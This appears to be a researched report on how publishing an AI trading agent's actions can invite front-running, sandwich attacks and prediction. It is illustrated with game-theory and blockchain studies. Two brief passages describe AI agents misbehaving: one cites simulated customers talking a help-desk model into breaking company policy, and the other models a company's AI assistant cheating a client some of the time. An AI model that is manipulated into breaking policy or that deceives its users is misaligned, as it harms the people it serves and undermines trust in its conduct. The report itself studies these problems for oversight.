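# When disclosing an AI agent's interventions changes whether they work

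## How publishing an action can change its effect

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with little human supervision. It plans its own steps and uses outside tools and services to carry them out. Agents write code, answer customers and, increasingly, trade. Ang reported in *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026) that the American brokerage Robinhood introduced trading agents powered by OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, and that its customers opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts before the end of that month.

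Suppose that one of these agents must buy many shares. A single big order would push the price up, so the agent splits the purchase into equal parts and buys one every ten minutes. Its operator publishes a running record of its trades so that outsiders can check on it. After the third purchase, anyone reading the record can predict the fourth. A rival buys just before it, sells to the agent at a higher price and keeps the difference. Publishing the record therefore makes the agent worse at its job. A similar arrangement existed in Alpha Arena, a contest of late 2025 in which AI models traded cryptocurrency. The contest made the models' wallet addresses public, and according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*, spectators could copy the trades through an outside service.

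Publicity can also make an action more effective. When a central bank announces that it will keep interest rates low, households and firms may borrow more because of the announcement alone. The trade and the announcement are both interventions, which are actions meant to change what other people or systems do. A loan, a software repair or a persuasive message can be one too. The rival's purchase is a strategic response, which occurs when someone learns of an intervention and changes their behaviour to profit from it or escape it. The question is whether disclosure that comes late, gives only totals, or goes only to a regulator can keep oversight meaningful without defeating the intervention.

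### What an agent's log holds

An action log records what an AI agent did, when, and on what inputs or instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as the task, the available tools and any standing instructions from the developer. Execution is a loop in which the underlying model produces text, often including a chain of reasoning, then calls a tool such as a web search and receives the result. The loop can run for a few steps or for thousands. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade.

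An agent's final answer alone can mislead. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's version history. Kirgis and colleagues studied a simulated airline help desk in which two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same success score, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy roughly four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash.

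*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller scheme for monitoring agents in use, which combines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers are marks on an agent's outputs that let a bank, for example, recognise that it is dealing with an agent and perhaps which one. A regulator who hears of a scam can trace the identifier to the company that runs the agent. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks bad behaviour as it happens. It suits clear breaches, such as an agent using a tool that its permissions exclude, and it needs no stored record. Activity logs are useful for later investigations, because some harms appear only after months or only when someone compares the records of many agents, as with agents that collude on prices.

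Chan and colleagues propose more detailed logs for riskier activities, and they suggest that trading agents might face monitoring at least as strict as human traders do. More detail costs more, takes more expertise to read and exposes more about users. The privacy concern is serious because a log of an agent that runs someone's affairs is close to a log of that person's life. Trading logs raise a separate concern, since an accurate log that reveals nothing private can still be worth money to a rival.

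### Four choices about disclosure

Whoever holds such a log has to decide what to disclose, to whom, when, and in how much detail.

The operator can publish a rule, an action or a reason. Rule disclosure means publishing how an agent or authority decides, for instance "buy whenever the price falls 2% below the week's average". Action disclosure means publishing a particular action, before or after the agent takes it. A reason is the instruction or chain of reasoning behind the action. Publishing a rule or a reason can also reveal an action. If a rule leaves nothing to chance and its inputs are public, anyone can work out the action from the rule. Reasons can reveal future actions because an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it acts.

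When an agent chooses its actions at random, knowing its rule for choosing does not reveal its next action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability one third. An opponent gains nothing from learning this rule, but wins every time if they learn the robot's next move.

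Confidential disclosure gives the full record to a regulator, auditor or vetted researcher but not to the public. Chan and colleagues describe levels of access in which the reader can see all records, run approved searches, or see named records after showing a compelling reason. The CFTC, which regulates American derivatives markets, already collects identifying information on traders above a set volume so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. Confidentiality keeps the record from rivals, but the public then has to trust the regulator's account of what it contains.

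Delayed disclosure means publishing the record only after a set time or event. The share-buying agent could publish its trades on the evening after its last purchase, when there are no more purchases to predict, unless it plans to do the same again next week. But Chan warns in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter account of the same proposal, that acting slowly on what the records contain could be harmful when AI is advancing quickly.

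Aggregated disclosure means publishing totals or averages instead of individual actions. A monthly total of shares bought would be of little use to a rival or to a customer who suspects that a particular trade was crooked. An operator can combine choices about detail, timing and audience, for instance by sending a regulator every trade immediately and giving the public quarterly totals.

### How people respond to what they learn

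Front-running is trading ahead of an order one knows is coming, to profit from the price change it causes. The rival in the opening example is a front-runner, and so is a sandwich trader, who buys just before someone else's order and sells just after it. FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* bars American brokers from one form of this. A broker with material, non-public knowledge of an imminent block trade, generally one of 10,000 shares or more, may not trade in that security until the information is public or stale. The information does not count as public until the whole block is complete and has been reported to the market.

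Index funds have no such protection. They must buy the shares that enter their index, and other traders can buy those shares first. Euromoney's *Front-Running*, a glossary entry, describes this practice as generally legal because it does not rely on non-public information. An operator who published an agent's planned trades would therefore tell rivals what was coming and quite possibly remove the legal objection to their trading on it.

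Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant quote this original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity may be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, a lending agent might find that people who pay their phone bills early also repay their loans. If the bank publishes this, every applicant will start paying early, and early payment will no longer help the bank much in predicting who will repay.

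The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that forecasts based on past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect. The standard example is the old statistical link between higher inflation and lower unemployment. If a government tried to exploit this link by keeping inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation, and the gain in jobs would fade. Similarly, a good record that an AI agent built up in secret is weak evidence of how the agent will perform once others can read that record. The critique also supports openness, because outsiders' responses are easier to predict when they understand the rule they are responding to.

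### One inspection, two firms

A small example shows how publication can help or hurt the same policy. Two firms each gain 40 by cheating, the fine is 100, and an AI agent can inspect only one firm each week. Assume that an inspection always finds cheating, that the fine is subtracted from the firm's gain, and that firms care only about how much money they make on average.

If the agent publishes a schedule that names Firm A, Firm A stays honest, because cheating would bring in 40 but lead to a fine of 100. Firm B cheats because it can see that it isn't named. If the agent instead publishes only that it will choose by tossing a fair coin, a firm that cheats has a 50% chance of being fined 100. The expected fine of 50 is more than the 40 gained by cheating, so both firms stay honest, provided that neither sees the result of the toss before deciding.

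If the gain from cheating rises from 40 to 60, naming the target becomes the better policy. Under the coin toss, both firms now cheat because the gain exceeds the expected fine of 50. The schedule still deters the firm it names, because that firm would face a fine of 100.

With *n* firms, *k* inspections, a fine *F* and a gain *g*, random inspection gives each firm an expected fine of *kF/n*, which deters every firm if *g* is below *kF/n* and none if *g* is above it. A published schedule deters the *k* firms it names whenever *g* is below *F*. The agent should therefore hide its targets when *g* is less than *kF/n* and announce them when *g* is between *kF/n* and *F*. Neither policy deters any firm when *g* is above *F*.

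The general result comes from Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), which uses the policing of speeding drivers as a metaphor for school examinations. The best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and how much monitoring costs. Incentives need to be concentrated on those who find the desired behaviour hard, and for students who struggle to learn, this means announcing exactly what the test requires. The firm that would give up 60 by being honest is like those students, because half a threat would not change its behaviour.

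An agent that concentrates its inspections can vary which firm it targets. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random crackdowns, which are intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance. In the two-firm case with a gain of 60, the agent could pick a firm at random each Monday and publish its name. This would keep one firm honest every week without either firm knowing its turn far ahead.

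All of this assumes that the firms believe the agent, and a delayed log can give them reason to. If the agent publishes each inspection after the week is over, the firms can check over a year that the coin was roughly fair, but they can't use past tosses to predict the next one. Delay protects finished or random actions much better than it protects habits. If the agent actually alternates between the firms, they can predict the next inspection from a few weeks of the same log.

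### What may differ for AI agents

Much of the evidence on disclosure and strategic response concerns human institutions such as central banks, securities regulators, police forces and courts. It is the best evidence available on many of these points, but AI agents differ from the people in those studies in ways that could affect whether the findings apply to them.

A human trader's reasons may survive only in memory and a few e-mails, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. When an agent has such a record, the argument is mostly about access to it. But some cloud providers let business customers use language models without logging, and a person who runs an open model on private hardware need not keep a log at all.

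AI agents also act at a speed and scale that, according to the same work, defy traditional monitoring. An agent that completes a purchase in a minute could perhaps publish it within the hour, while a pension fund that builds up a holding over weeks could not. But a rival's agent can read the record just as quickly, and can search years of old entries for habits that a human reader would miss. Delays that suit human institutions may be too long or too short for agents.

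People can copy an AI agent and run the copy in a simulation. Withholding the agent's log therefore protects less than it seems to, because a rival with the same model and instructions may be able to see the agent's next move in advance. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, proved that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulating side benefits. A contest between a buyer and a front-runner over a few cents of price is close to zero-sum.

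When a lack of trust prevents cooperation, simulation can help both sides. In the paper's main example, Alice considers handing $100,000 of savings to a company's AI assistant. An honest assistant would earn $50,000 for Alice and the company to split, and a dishonest one would take everything. If Alice can't check the assistant, she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to test a copy first, there is a new equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning. The company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The bad equilibrium, in which she walks away without testing, is still possible.

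That result depends on the test revealing the agent's actual choice. In the 2024 work by Kovařík and colleagues, the agent can use random numbers that the copy cannot reproduce, so Alice learns only the rule the agent uses to choose. In a similar game with a $40,000 profit, the company can then supply an agent that cooperates only a little over 83% of the time. If Alice had already paid for the test, she would still trust the agent, because the odds barely favour her. But she would not earn back the cost of testing, so she does not test, and the deal collapses. The randomness that protects the rock-paper-scissors player here removes Alice's reason to trust the agent. Cooperation can return if Alice can also trust the agent partially, with less to gain and much less to lose. The company then has a reason to keep the cooperation rate at about 88%, because she would switch to the cautious option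 if it were lower. If testing is cheap enough, both sides profit.

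## AI trading agents whose trades can be foreseen

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and anyone can read. To trade on one, an agent signs an order stating which token it is selling, how much, and the least it will accept in return. On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for this kind of trading, an ordinary order waits in a public queue, the mempool, until someone puts it into a block, and a new block arrives about every 12 seconds. While the order waits, anyone can read it, and a rival can pay to have its own order placed first. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, concludes that agents must treat the public queue as hostile.

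### A sandwich trade in numbers

Many blockchain traders trade with a pool of two tokens instead of another person. A formula sets the price, usually by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 100 A and 100 B, so the product is 10,000. An agent that spends 10 A brings the pool to 110 A. The pool must then hold 10,000/110, or 90.91 B, so the agent receives 9.09 B.

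A rival who reads the waiting order can trade on both sides of it:

| Step | Trader receives | Pool then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rival spends 5 A | 4.76 B | 105 A and 95.24 B |
| Agent spends 10 A | 8.28 B | 115 A and 86.96 B |
| Rival sells 4.76 B | 5.97 A | 109.03 A and 91.72 B |

The rival makes a profit of about 0.97 A, and the agent is 0.81 B worse off. The rival can do this without having to judge what either token is worth.

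The agent protects itself mainly by setting a minimum amount it will accept. If it refuses anything below 9 B, about 1% under the expected amount, the rival can spend only about 0.53 A before the agent trades and earns about 0.11 A. But a tight minimum makes the order fail more often when the price moves for ordinary reasons. The minimum is also part of the public order, so the rival knows exactly how far it can move the price before the order fails.

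### The CoinAlg Bind

Hiding an order until it executes would stop this attack, unless rivals can predict the order before the agent sends it. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies that problem for collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, trading programs such as robo-advisers and AI-run crypto funds that invest for many people at once. The "bind" is that a public strategy loses profit to outsiders, while a private one lets insiders profit at the investors' expense.

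The model has four levels of disclosure: the public knows nothing about the fund's next trade, only which assets it involves, the assets and the direction, or everything. Privacy is the total variation distance between what outsiders expect the fund to do and what it will do. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same set of outcomes. A strategy is ε-private if the distance, averaged over market states, is at least ε.

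Suppose a fund is certain to buy a large amount of ether, Ethereum's own currency, with dollars. An outsider who knows nothing about the fund's plans considers eight trades equally likely, because there are two possible pairs of assets, two directions and two sizes.

| What the public knows | Trades still possible | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.875 |
| Assets | 4 | 0.75 |
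| Assets and direction | 2 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 |

Fábrega and colleagues define fairness by comparing two copies of the same market. In one, an insider who can predict the fund perfectly trades just before and just after it. In the other, an outsider trades at the same points using only public information. For a threshold α and a probability *t*, the fund is fair if for every insider there is an outsider strategy for which the gap in earnings exceeds α with probability at most *t*. This definition is narrow, because a fund that everyone can exploit equally well counts as fair even if its investors do badly.

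The first theorem is that unfairness requires privacy, meaning that an insider who can reliably earn more than any outsider must know something about the coming trades that the public does not. The proof runs the insider's method on a stream of predictions and uses the earnings to tell whether the predictions were the real ones or the public's guesses. The definition of privacy needs repair because it covers every set of market states, including sets of one. As written, it requires outsiders to be ignorant in every state, but an insider needs them to be ignorant only in some.

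A private fund is not necessarily unfair, because the information it hides may be worthless. An insider gains little from knowing that a fund will make a trade too small to move the price. Fábrega and colleagues add that a private fund is unfair whenever the hidden information is worth money, which follows almost directly from the definitions.

### Extortion in a repeated game

If the strategy is public, a rival can copy each trade before the fund makes it, or sandwich a purchase by buying just before the fund and selling just after. In a single encounter, the fund can prevent sandwiching by setting its price limit just above the current price. Any purchase ahead of it then makes the fund's own trade fail, so the rival has no trade to profit from. Fábrega and colleagues define the cost of transparency as the profit a public fund loses compared with an otherwise identical private fund, and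 they prove that this cost is zero in the one-off game.

The defence is weaker against a rival who repeatedly targets the fund. A tight limit makes the fund's trades easy to block, since a small purchase pushes the price past the limit. The rival can threaten to block every future trade unless the fund loosens its limit enough to allow a sandwich attack. The paper simplifies this to a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, the fund offers the rival a share of the profit, and the rival either accepts or pays to destroy the whole profit.

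For example, suppose the profit is 100 a round and the fund values each round at 90% of the one before. If the fund gives up 50 every time, the 50 it keeps each round is worth 500 in total. If it refuses, it earns at most 100 once and nothing afterwards. Refusing becomes the better choice only if the rival demands more than 90 a round.

Carrying out the threat costs the rival money, so the fund might not believe it. The theorem therefore assumes the rival can commit in advance, for instance through a smart contract, a blockchain program that would carry out the punishment automatically. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because the fund could try to commit first by locking its tight limit into its own contract, and then the threat would gain the rival nothing. The model also treats all rivals as one. If there were many, each would prefer that somebody else paid for the blocking.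 The theorem shows that extortion is possible, but it is weak evidence that extortion would be common.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this dilemma "inherent and unavoidable". The game theory doesn't seem to support so strong a claim, but the claim is more plausible when rivals can copy the agent's trades, because a tight price limit does not stop a rival from buying first and keeping the asset.

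### What foresight cost a simulated fund

Fábrega and colleagues found no truly transparent CoinAlg to observe, so they simulated one on real market data. The data covered June 2024 to July 2025 and came from two pools on Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum. One pool paired ether with USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and the other paired it with PEPE, a volatile novelty coin. The simulated fund knew the future price at its next trading time and sent its orders privately, so a rival had to predict them without seeing them. The fund lost profit to the rival in all 3,072 combinations of settings tested.

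The paper illustrates the size of the losses with runs in which the fund started with 300 ether and the rival with 200 ether and 400,000 USDC:

| What the rival knew | What the rival did | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|---|
| The whole strategy | Copied each trade one block earlier | Lost nearly all its profit |
| The whole strategy | Sandwiched each trade | Profit fell by 27.6% |
| The strategy but not the trading times | Sandwiched around a guessed time | Profit fell, and the rival still earned a substantial amount |
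| Only "buy" or "sell", ten blocks ahead | Sandwiched, guessing a 1% price move | Profit fell by 17.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for private funds because an insider who leaks a single bit before each trade, perhaps through the timing of a harmless signal, does almost two-thirds as much damage as a sandwich trader who knows the whole strategy.

The fund's perfect foresight makes copying look better than it would be in practice, because a rival who copies a real fund also copies its mistakes. Sandwiching depends much less on whether the fund is right. The simulation also favored the fund by cancelling any harm from the rival's closing trade. The rival left trades alone when they barely moved the price, because fees on the two legs of a sandwich cost at least 0.1% of the stake in the ether and USDC pool.

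Conventional finance handles this dilemma by letting firms keep their strategies secret and using investor-protection law against insiders who abuse them. Many crypto funds fall outside those laws, so Fábrega and colleagues propose partial substitutes. In one, a private algorithm decides which trades would be good, and a published program picks among them at random inside secure hardware. Investors can check the published program, but insiders can't see its random numbers. The program will sometimes pick a worse trade, although a fund with a long horizon could randomise the timing of its trades with little loss. Another proposal is to certify which data went into training the fund's model, so that nobody can secretly train it to favour an insider.

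The third safeguard is a bounty for anyone who proves that a leak exists. The claimant submits a prediction before each trade and collects the bounty if every prediction is correct and luck is an implausible explanation. If each trade were equally likely to be a buy or a sell, the paper's suggested standard would require 128 correct predictions in a row, which would take 64 days for a fund that trades twice a day. The bounty could therefore expose a lasting leak but would miss an insider who used one only occasionally.

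### Predicting an agent from its history

If an agent's past trades are regular enough, a rival may be able to predict its next one without knowing its strategy. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, point out that many trading agents follow nearly deterministic policies. They check prices at fixed intervals, trade when a price gap passes a threshold, and use a formula to set the size. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which trades go into a block and in what order.) The paper simulated an attacker who sees an agent's last 20 trades and guesses when and on which route it will trade next. The attacker was right every time against an agent with no randomness. Accuracy fell to 54.2% at a randomness setting of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 16.0% at 0.8.

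The agent's timing was easier to disguise than its choice of route. At the 0.4 setting, the attacker still guessed the route correctly 83.5% of the time because the agent kept returning to the same ones. Ye and colleagues favour a setting between 0.4 and 0.6, where they estimate that exposure falls by more than half for a modest loss of profit. However, their attacker used very simple rules, and a better one might predict the agent's trades more accurately despite the noise.

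At least one likely case has occurred outside simulation. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched three years of trades on six blockchains for sandwich attacks on orders that had some protection from front-running. On Base, where only the operator can see waiting orders, they found three wallets that sold a similar amount of ether for a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot placed trades in the neighbouring blocks, apparently by prediction alone. It made money on only 51% of its 239 sandwiches and grossed $206. As in the example of the two inspected firms, a record of past actions was enough to reveal a habit, but here prediction worked poorly compared with seeing the orders.

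### Transfers that announce the next trade

An agent that trades on several blockchains can reveal its plans when it moves money through a bridge, a service that carries assets or instructions from one blockchain to another. When a user asks a bridge to move tokens and swap them on arrival, the bridge often publishes the instruction on the first blockchain so that independent relayers can pass it on. A rival can read the instruction, buy on the second blockchain before it arrives, and sell once the swap has gone through.

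*The Walls Have Ears* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) searched 4.8 million transfers over two bridges between late 2022 and April 2026 for this pattern and found 19,390 candidate attacks with a total profit of $558,069. In one, the attacker made its purchase seven blocks before the victim's swap and earned 21.4%, while an ordinary sandwich bot that attacked the same swap later earned 0.8%. The total is approximate, because two unrelated trades can happen to fall on either side of a swap. The rates of return were also spread roughly evenly around zero, as one would expect if many of the candidates were coincidences.

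Keeping the last step of a trade private doesn't help if the first step was public. Of the 1,461 candidates that ended on Ethereum, 79.6% involved a privately submitted swap. Attackers can also have a long time to act. *SoK* (2026), a survey of maximal extractable value (MEV), gives average delays of 798 seconds for instructions sent from Ethereum to Arbitrum and 83 seconds for those sent to Optimism. Both networks are built on top of Ethereum, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on these routes in test networks.

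The simplest remedy Li and colleagues suggest is for the bridge to announce only that the user wants to swap a certain amount of one token for another, and to choose the pool and route on arrival. A rival would still know the direction of the trade, which was enough to do damage in the Uniswap simulation, but would have to guess where to buy. Encrypting the instruction would hide more, but would require trusting a committee to decrypt it honestly.

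### The public record of trading agents

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, surveyed more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and examined ten investment projects closely. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds. Even where the wallet addresses were public, Yu and colleagues could not confirm that an AI had made the trades, because a public blockchain records which wallet signed an order but not whether a program or a person decided on it. An action log would need to include the agent's inputs and instructions to show who made the decision.

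In the same study, 11 project treasuries were $34.3 million ahead on paper by the end of February 2026, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' own tokens were $191.7 million behind. Among the wallets that made money, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. These losses don't measure front-running, because the treasuries held baskets of other tokens, while the public mostly held the project's token, whose price depended on enthusiasm for the project and on when people bought. A treasury's trades can be fully visible and profitable without its token holders receiving any of the money.

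Alpha Arena, the trading contest run by the company Nof1, came closer to a test of agents trading in full view. It ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025 and gave six models $10,000 each. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) reported the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
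| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Neither ForkLog nor Yu and colleagues estimate how much of that, if any, came from making the models' positions public, and it can't be worked out from the balances because the contest had no matching set of hidden accounts. A simpler explanation is that the task was hard. Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, said the company had deliberately made it so by giving the models little except numerical price data, which they handled badly. The accounts were probably also too small to be worth sandwiching. Spectators who copied a model's purchase might even have helped it by pushing the price up. Researchers could test the effect of disclosure by running the same model in pairs of accounts, one public and one hidden, with enough money to move the market.

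### Private order channels and whom they require one to trust

A private order channel sends an order directly to the people who build blocks, bypassing the public queue. In this report's terms, this is confidential disclosure for a few seconds, followed by full action disclosure when the blockchain publishes the trade in a block, so an overseer who reads finished trades loses almost no information. The trader has to trust whoever sees the order early, and Heimbach and colleagues compared how far that trust was justified between July 2023 and June 2026.

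| Protection | Whom the trader must trust | Sandwiches found |
|---|---|---|
| Private line or order auction (Ethereum) | Block builders, and in an auction also its operator and the bidders | 30,607 |
| One company orders all trades (Base, Arbitrum) | That company | 1,889 on Base, none on Arbitrum |
| Orders go only to upcoming block producers (Solana, Monad) | Those producers | 28.0 million on Solana, none on Monad |
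| Public queue, first come, first served (Tron) | The ordering rule | 38,567 |

On Ethereum, the evidence suggests that private orders leaked through auctions. These show the orders to traders who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards, and the user gets part of the winning bid. About 63% of the victims' orders appeared in the records of at least one auction. One auction service, Blink, shows the whole order to traders it has approved, so its protection depends on their good behaviour. Two others reveal less on their own. MEV-Share publishes a coded fingerprint of each order with a few hints, while MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys. But a trader who receives both can compute the fingerprints of MEVBlocker's orders, see which ones match MEV-Share's, and discard the decoys. Heimbach and colleagues consider this a plausible route for many attacks but can't prove that the attacker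 used it.

Closing one source of exposure can move it elsewhere, as happened on Solana. Half of the early sandwich attacks were in blocks from producers whose blocks contained a disproportionate number of them. After a semi-public queue closed and suspect producers faced several rounds of penalties, that share fell to 2%, but attacks continued at about 20,000 a day. The victims are now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. The largest group uses Axiom, which had attached a "don't front-run" flag to 98.5% of its users' sandwiched orders since the flag became available. The flag applies to only one route to the block producer, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using that route.

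Fábrega and colleagues assume that a private fund escapes sandwiches entirely. That is a reasonable approximation on some networks but not on others. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that sandwiches are rare and usually unprofitable on Ethereum's add-on networks with private queues, and that most of the suspicious patterns there are false alarms. The low counts on Base and Arbitrum fit that finding. On Ethereum itself, *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwiches against private orders in two months of late 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000.

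### Batch auctions

A batch auction makes the order of trades irrelevant instead of hiding it. It collects orders for a short period and settles all trades in the same pair of tokens at a single price. If the rival from the earlier example puts both its purchase and its sale into the agent's batch, it buys and sells at the same price and earns nothing. Cowswap, one of the protections that Fábrega and colleagues mention, uses batch auctions.

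Batching protects the agent only from trades within the same batch. A rival who can predict the agent's order can still buy in the batch before it and sell in the batch after. If nobody else trades in the meantime, the rival makes the same 0.97 A as before. An agent with a public or easily guessed strategy therefore needs some unpredictability in addition to batching. Central banks that publish their rules face the same issue.

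Batch auctions add another party that the user must trust. The user typically signs an intent, which states the result they want, and specialists called solvers compete to find trades that deliver it. A solver sees the intent before settlement and could trade on it elsewhere, or could deliver only the minimum the user will accept and keep the difference. Competition between solvers and a strict minimum in the intent both limit the second abuse. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found only one formal analysis of intent-based systems, so it is hard to say how well those limits protect an AI agent that trades through solvers all day.

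## Trade disclosure and market manipulation

A sandwich trader profits from knowing that an order is coming. On a stock market, an order can also reveal what the trader knows about the value of a share, so an informed trader has that knowledge to hide as well as the order. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s and calculated how much secrecy is worth to the trader.

### The value of hidden information

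Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) introduced the standard model. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. In this literature, "insider" covers anyone with private information, including a fund that has done better research. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of these trades, see only the total of all orders. They set the price at the share's expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

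Say that the market makers expect a value of $100, with a standard deviation σᵥ of $10, and that the noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation σᵤ of 1,000 shares. Both quantities follow a normal distribution. Kyle proved that there is only one equilibrium in which orders and prices are linear functions of what each side sees:

| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
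| Insider's order | (σᵤ/σᵥ) × (true value − expected value) | 100 shares per dollar of mispricing |
| Price change | (σᵥ/2σᵤ) × total order | $5 per 1,000 shares |
| Insider's average profit | ½σᵥσᵤ | $5,000 |

If the share is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, which pushes the price up to $105 on average and leaves a profit of $5 a share, or $5,000. Buying 1,500 would push the price to $107.50 and earn only $3,750, and buying 500 would earn the same $3,750. The profit comes from the noise traders, whose orders hide the insider's. If they traded twice as much, the insider would too, and would earn twice the profit. The price reflects half of what the insider knows, in the sense that the variance of the share's value, given the price, falls by half.

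Now suppose the insider had to publish the order before it executed. The market makers would see a purchase of 1,000 shares, divide by 100, and raise the price to $110, so the insider would earn nothing.

### Trades published afterwards

American law requires company directors and senior managers to publish their trades after making them. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this requirement to the version of Kyle's model with several rounds of trading.

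With two rounds, the insider can't trade as before. The first published trade would reveal the share's value, and the market makers would then offer to trade any amount at that value in the second round. The insider could exploit this by selling a few shares in the first round, so that the market makers concluded the share was worth less than it is, and then buying a huge number at too low a price. The first trade must therefore be partly random. The market makers then know that they can't infer the exact value from it, so they keep adjusting the price to the orders they receive.

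*Kyle Meets Friedman* (Yan, Yang and colleagues) gives formulas for how much randomness the insider adds. In the example, with the same amount of noise trading in each round, the first order is about 71 shares per dollar of mispricing plus a random number of shares with a standard deviation of 707. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 buys 707 shares on average, but about 16% of the time the random part is so negative that the insider sells, even though the shares are underpriced. The insider accepts this to keep half of the information for the second round, when there is no future trade to protect and so no reason to add noise.

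*Confidential Treatment Requests* (Lew and Teo, 2012) compares the insider's total profit over two rounds with and without disclosure. The other rows below follow from the two models' equations.

| | Trades stay secret | Each trade becomes public after its round |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's average total profit | $8,780 | $7,070 |
| Share of the uncertainty removed before round two | 31% | 50% |
| Price change per 1,000 shares in round one | $4.62 | $3.54 |

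Disclosure costs the insider about a fifth of the profit, which the noise traders keep, and prices become accurate sooner. This is much better for the public than having the insider publish each order in advance, because the insider would then earn nothing and have no reason to do any research. Even losing a fifth of the profit could discourage some research, but the model doesn't include this effect because the insider gets the information for free.

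The need to disguise trades also depends on what the insider expects to learn next. Yan and colleagues modelled an insider who receives information over time, and found that one who will learn at least as much tomorrow as today adds no noise to their trades. If 70% of the information comes in the first round and 30% in the second, the insider holds some back and uses half in each round. If the order is reversed, the insider uses all of it as it arrives. A trading agent that analyses fresh data every morning may therefore have little reason to disguise yesterday's trades, while an agent slowly exploiting a single discovery has a strong reason to disguise its trades.

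Regulators can also require insiders to publish their plans before trading. *Disclosing and Cooling-Off* models two such American rules, under which insiders disclose a trading plan when they adopt it and then wait before carrying it out. It finds that disclosure makes prices more informative but has mixed effects on welfare.

### Permission to publish later

American investment managers with more than $100 million must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. They can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for more time, usually up to a year. According to Lew and Teo, a manager has to show that it is in the middle of a specific investment programme and that publication would reveal the strategy and harm the fund. In 2011, the SEC let Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway wait an extra quarter before revealing that it was buying about $10 billion of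 IBM shares. The SEC turned down 17.4% of requests in a sample from 1999 to 2007, and 72.3% of Berkshire's 65 requests.

In Lew and Teo's model, the manager tells the SEC what it thinks the share is worth and, if allowed to delay disclosure, must keep trading in line with that forecast. An honest forecast is dangerous if the SEC refuses, because the manager must then publish its first trade, which matches the forecast. But a vague forecast commits the manager to bad trades if the SEC agrees. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above about 36%. If the SEC did not hold managers to their forecasts, applying would always be worthwhile.

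In both versions, noise traders are worse off when managers apply, because prices move more against them. Delay therefore partly transfers money from people who trade for ordinary reasons to people who know more than they do. This isn't a decisive objection to delay, since informed traders' research also makes prices accurate, but it makes harm to the fund a weak argument against disclosure by itself. The SEC has recently been moving towards less frequent publication. In February 2026, it proposed undoing a 2024 change that would have made many funds' holdings public more often than once a quarter, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes extended Form N-PORT deadlines and return to quarterly reporting* (2026).

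### Predatory trading

A fund in financial trouble may know nothing about its shares that other traders don't, except that it has to sell them. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when other large traders find this out.

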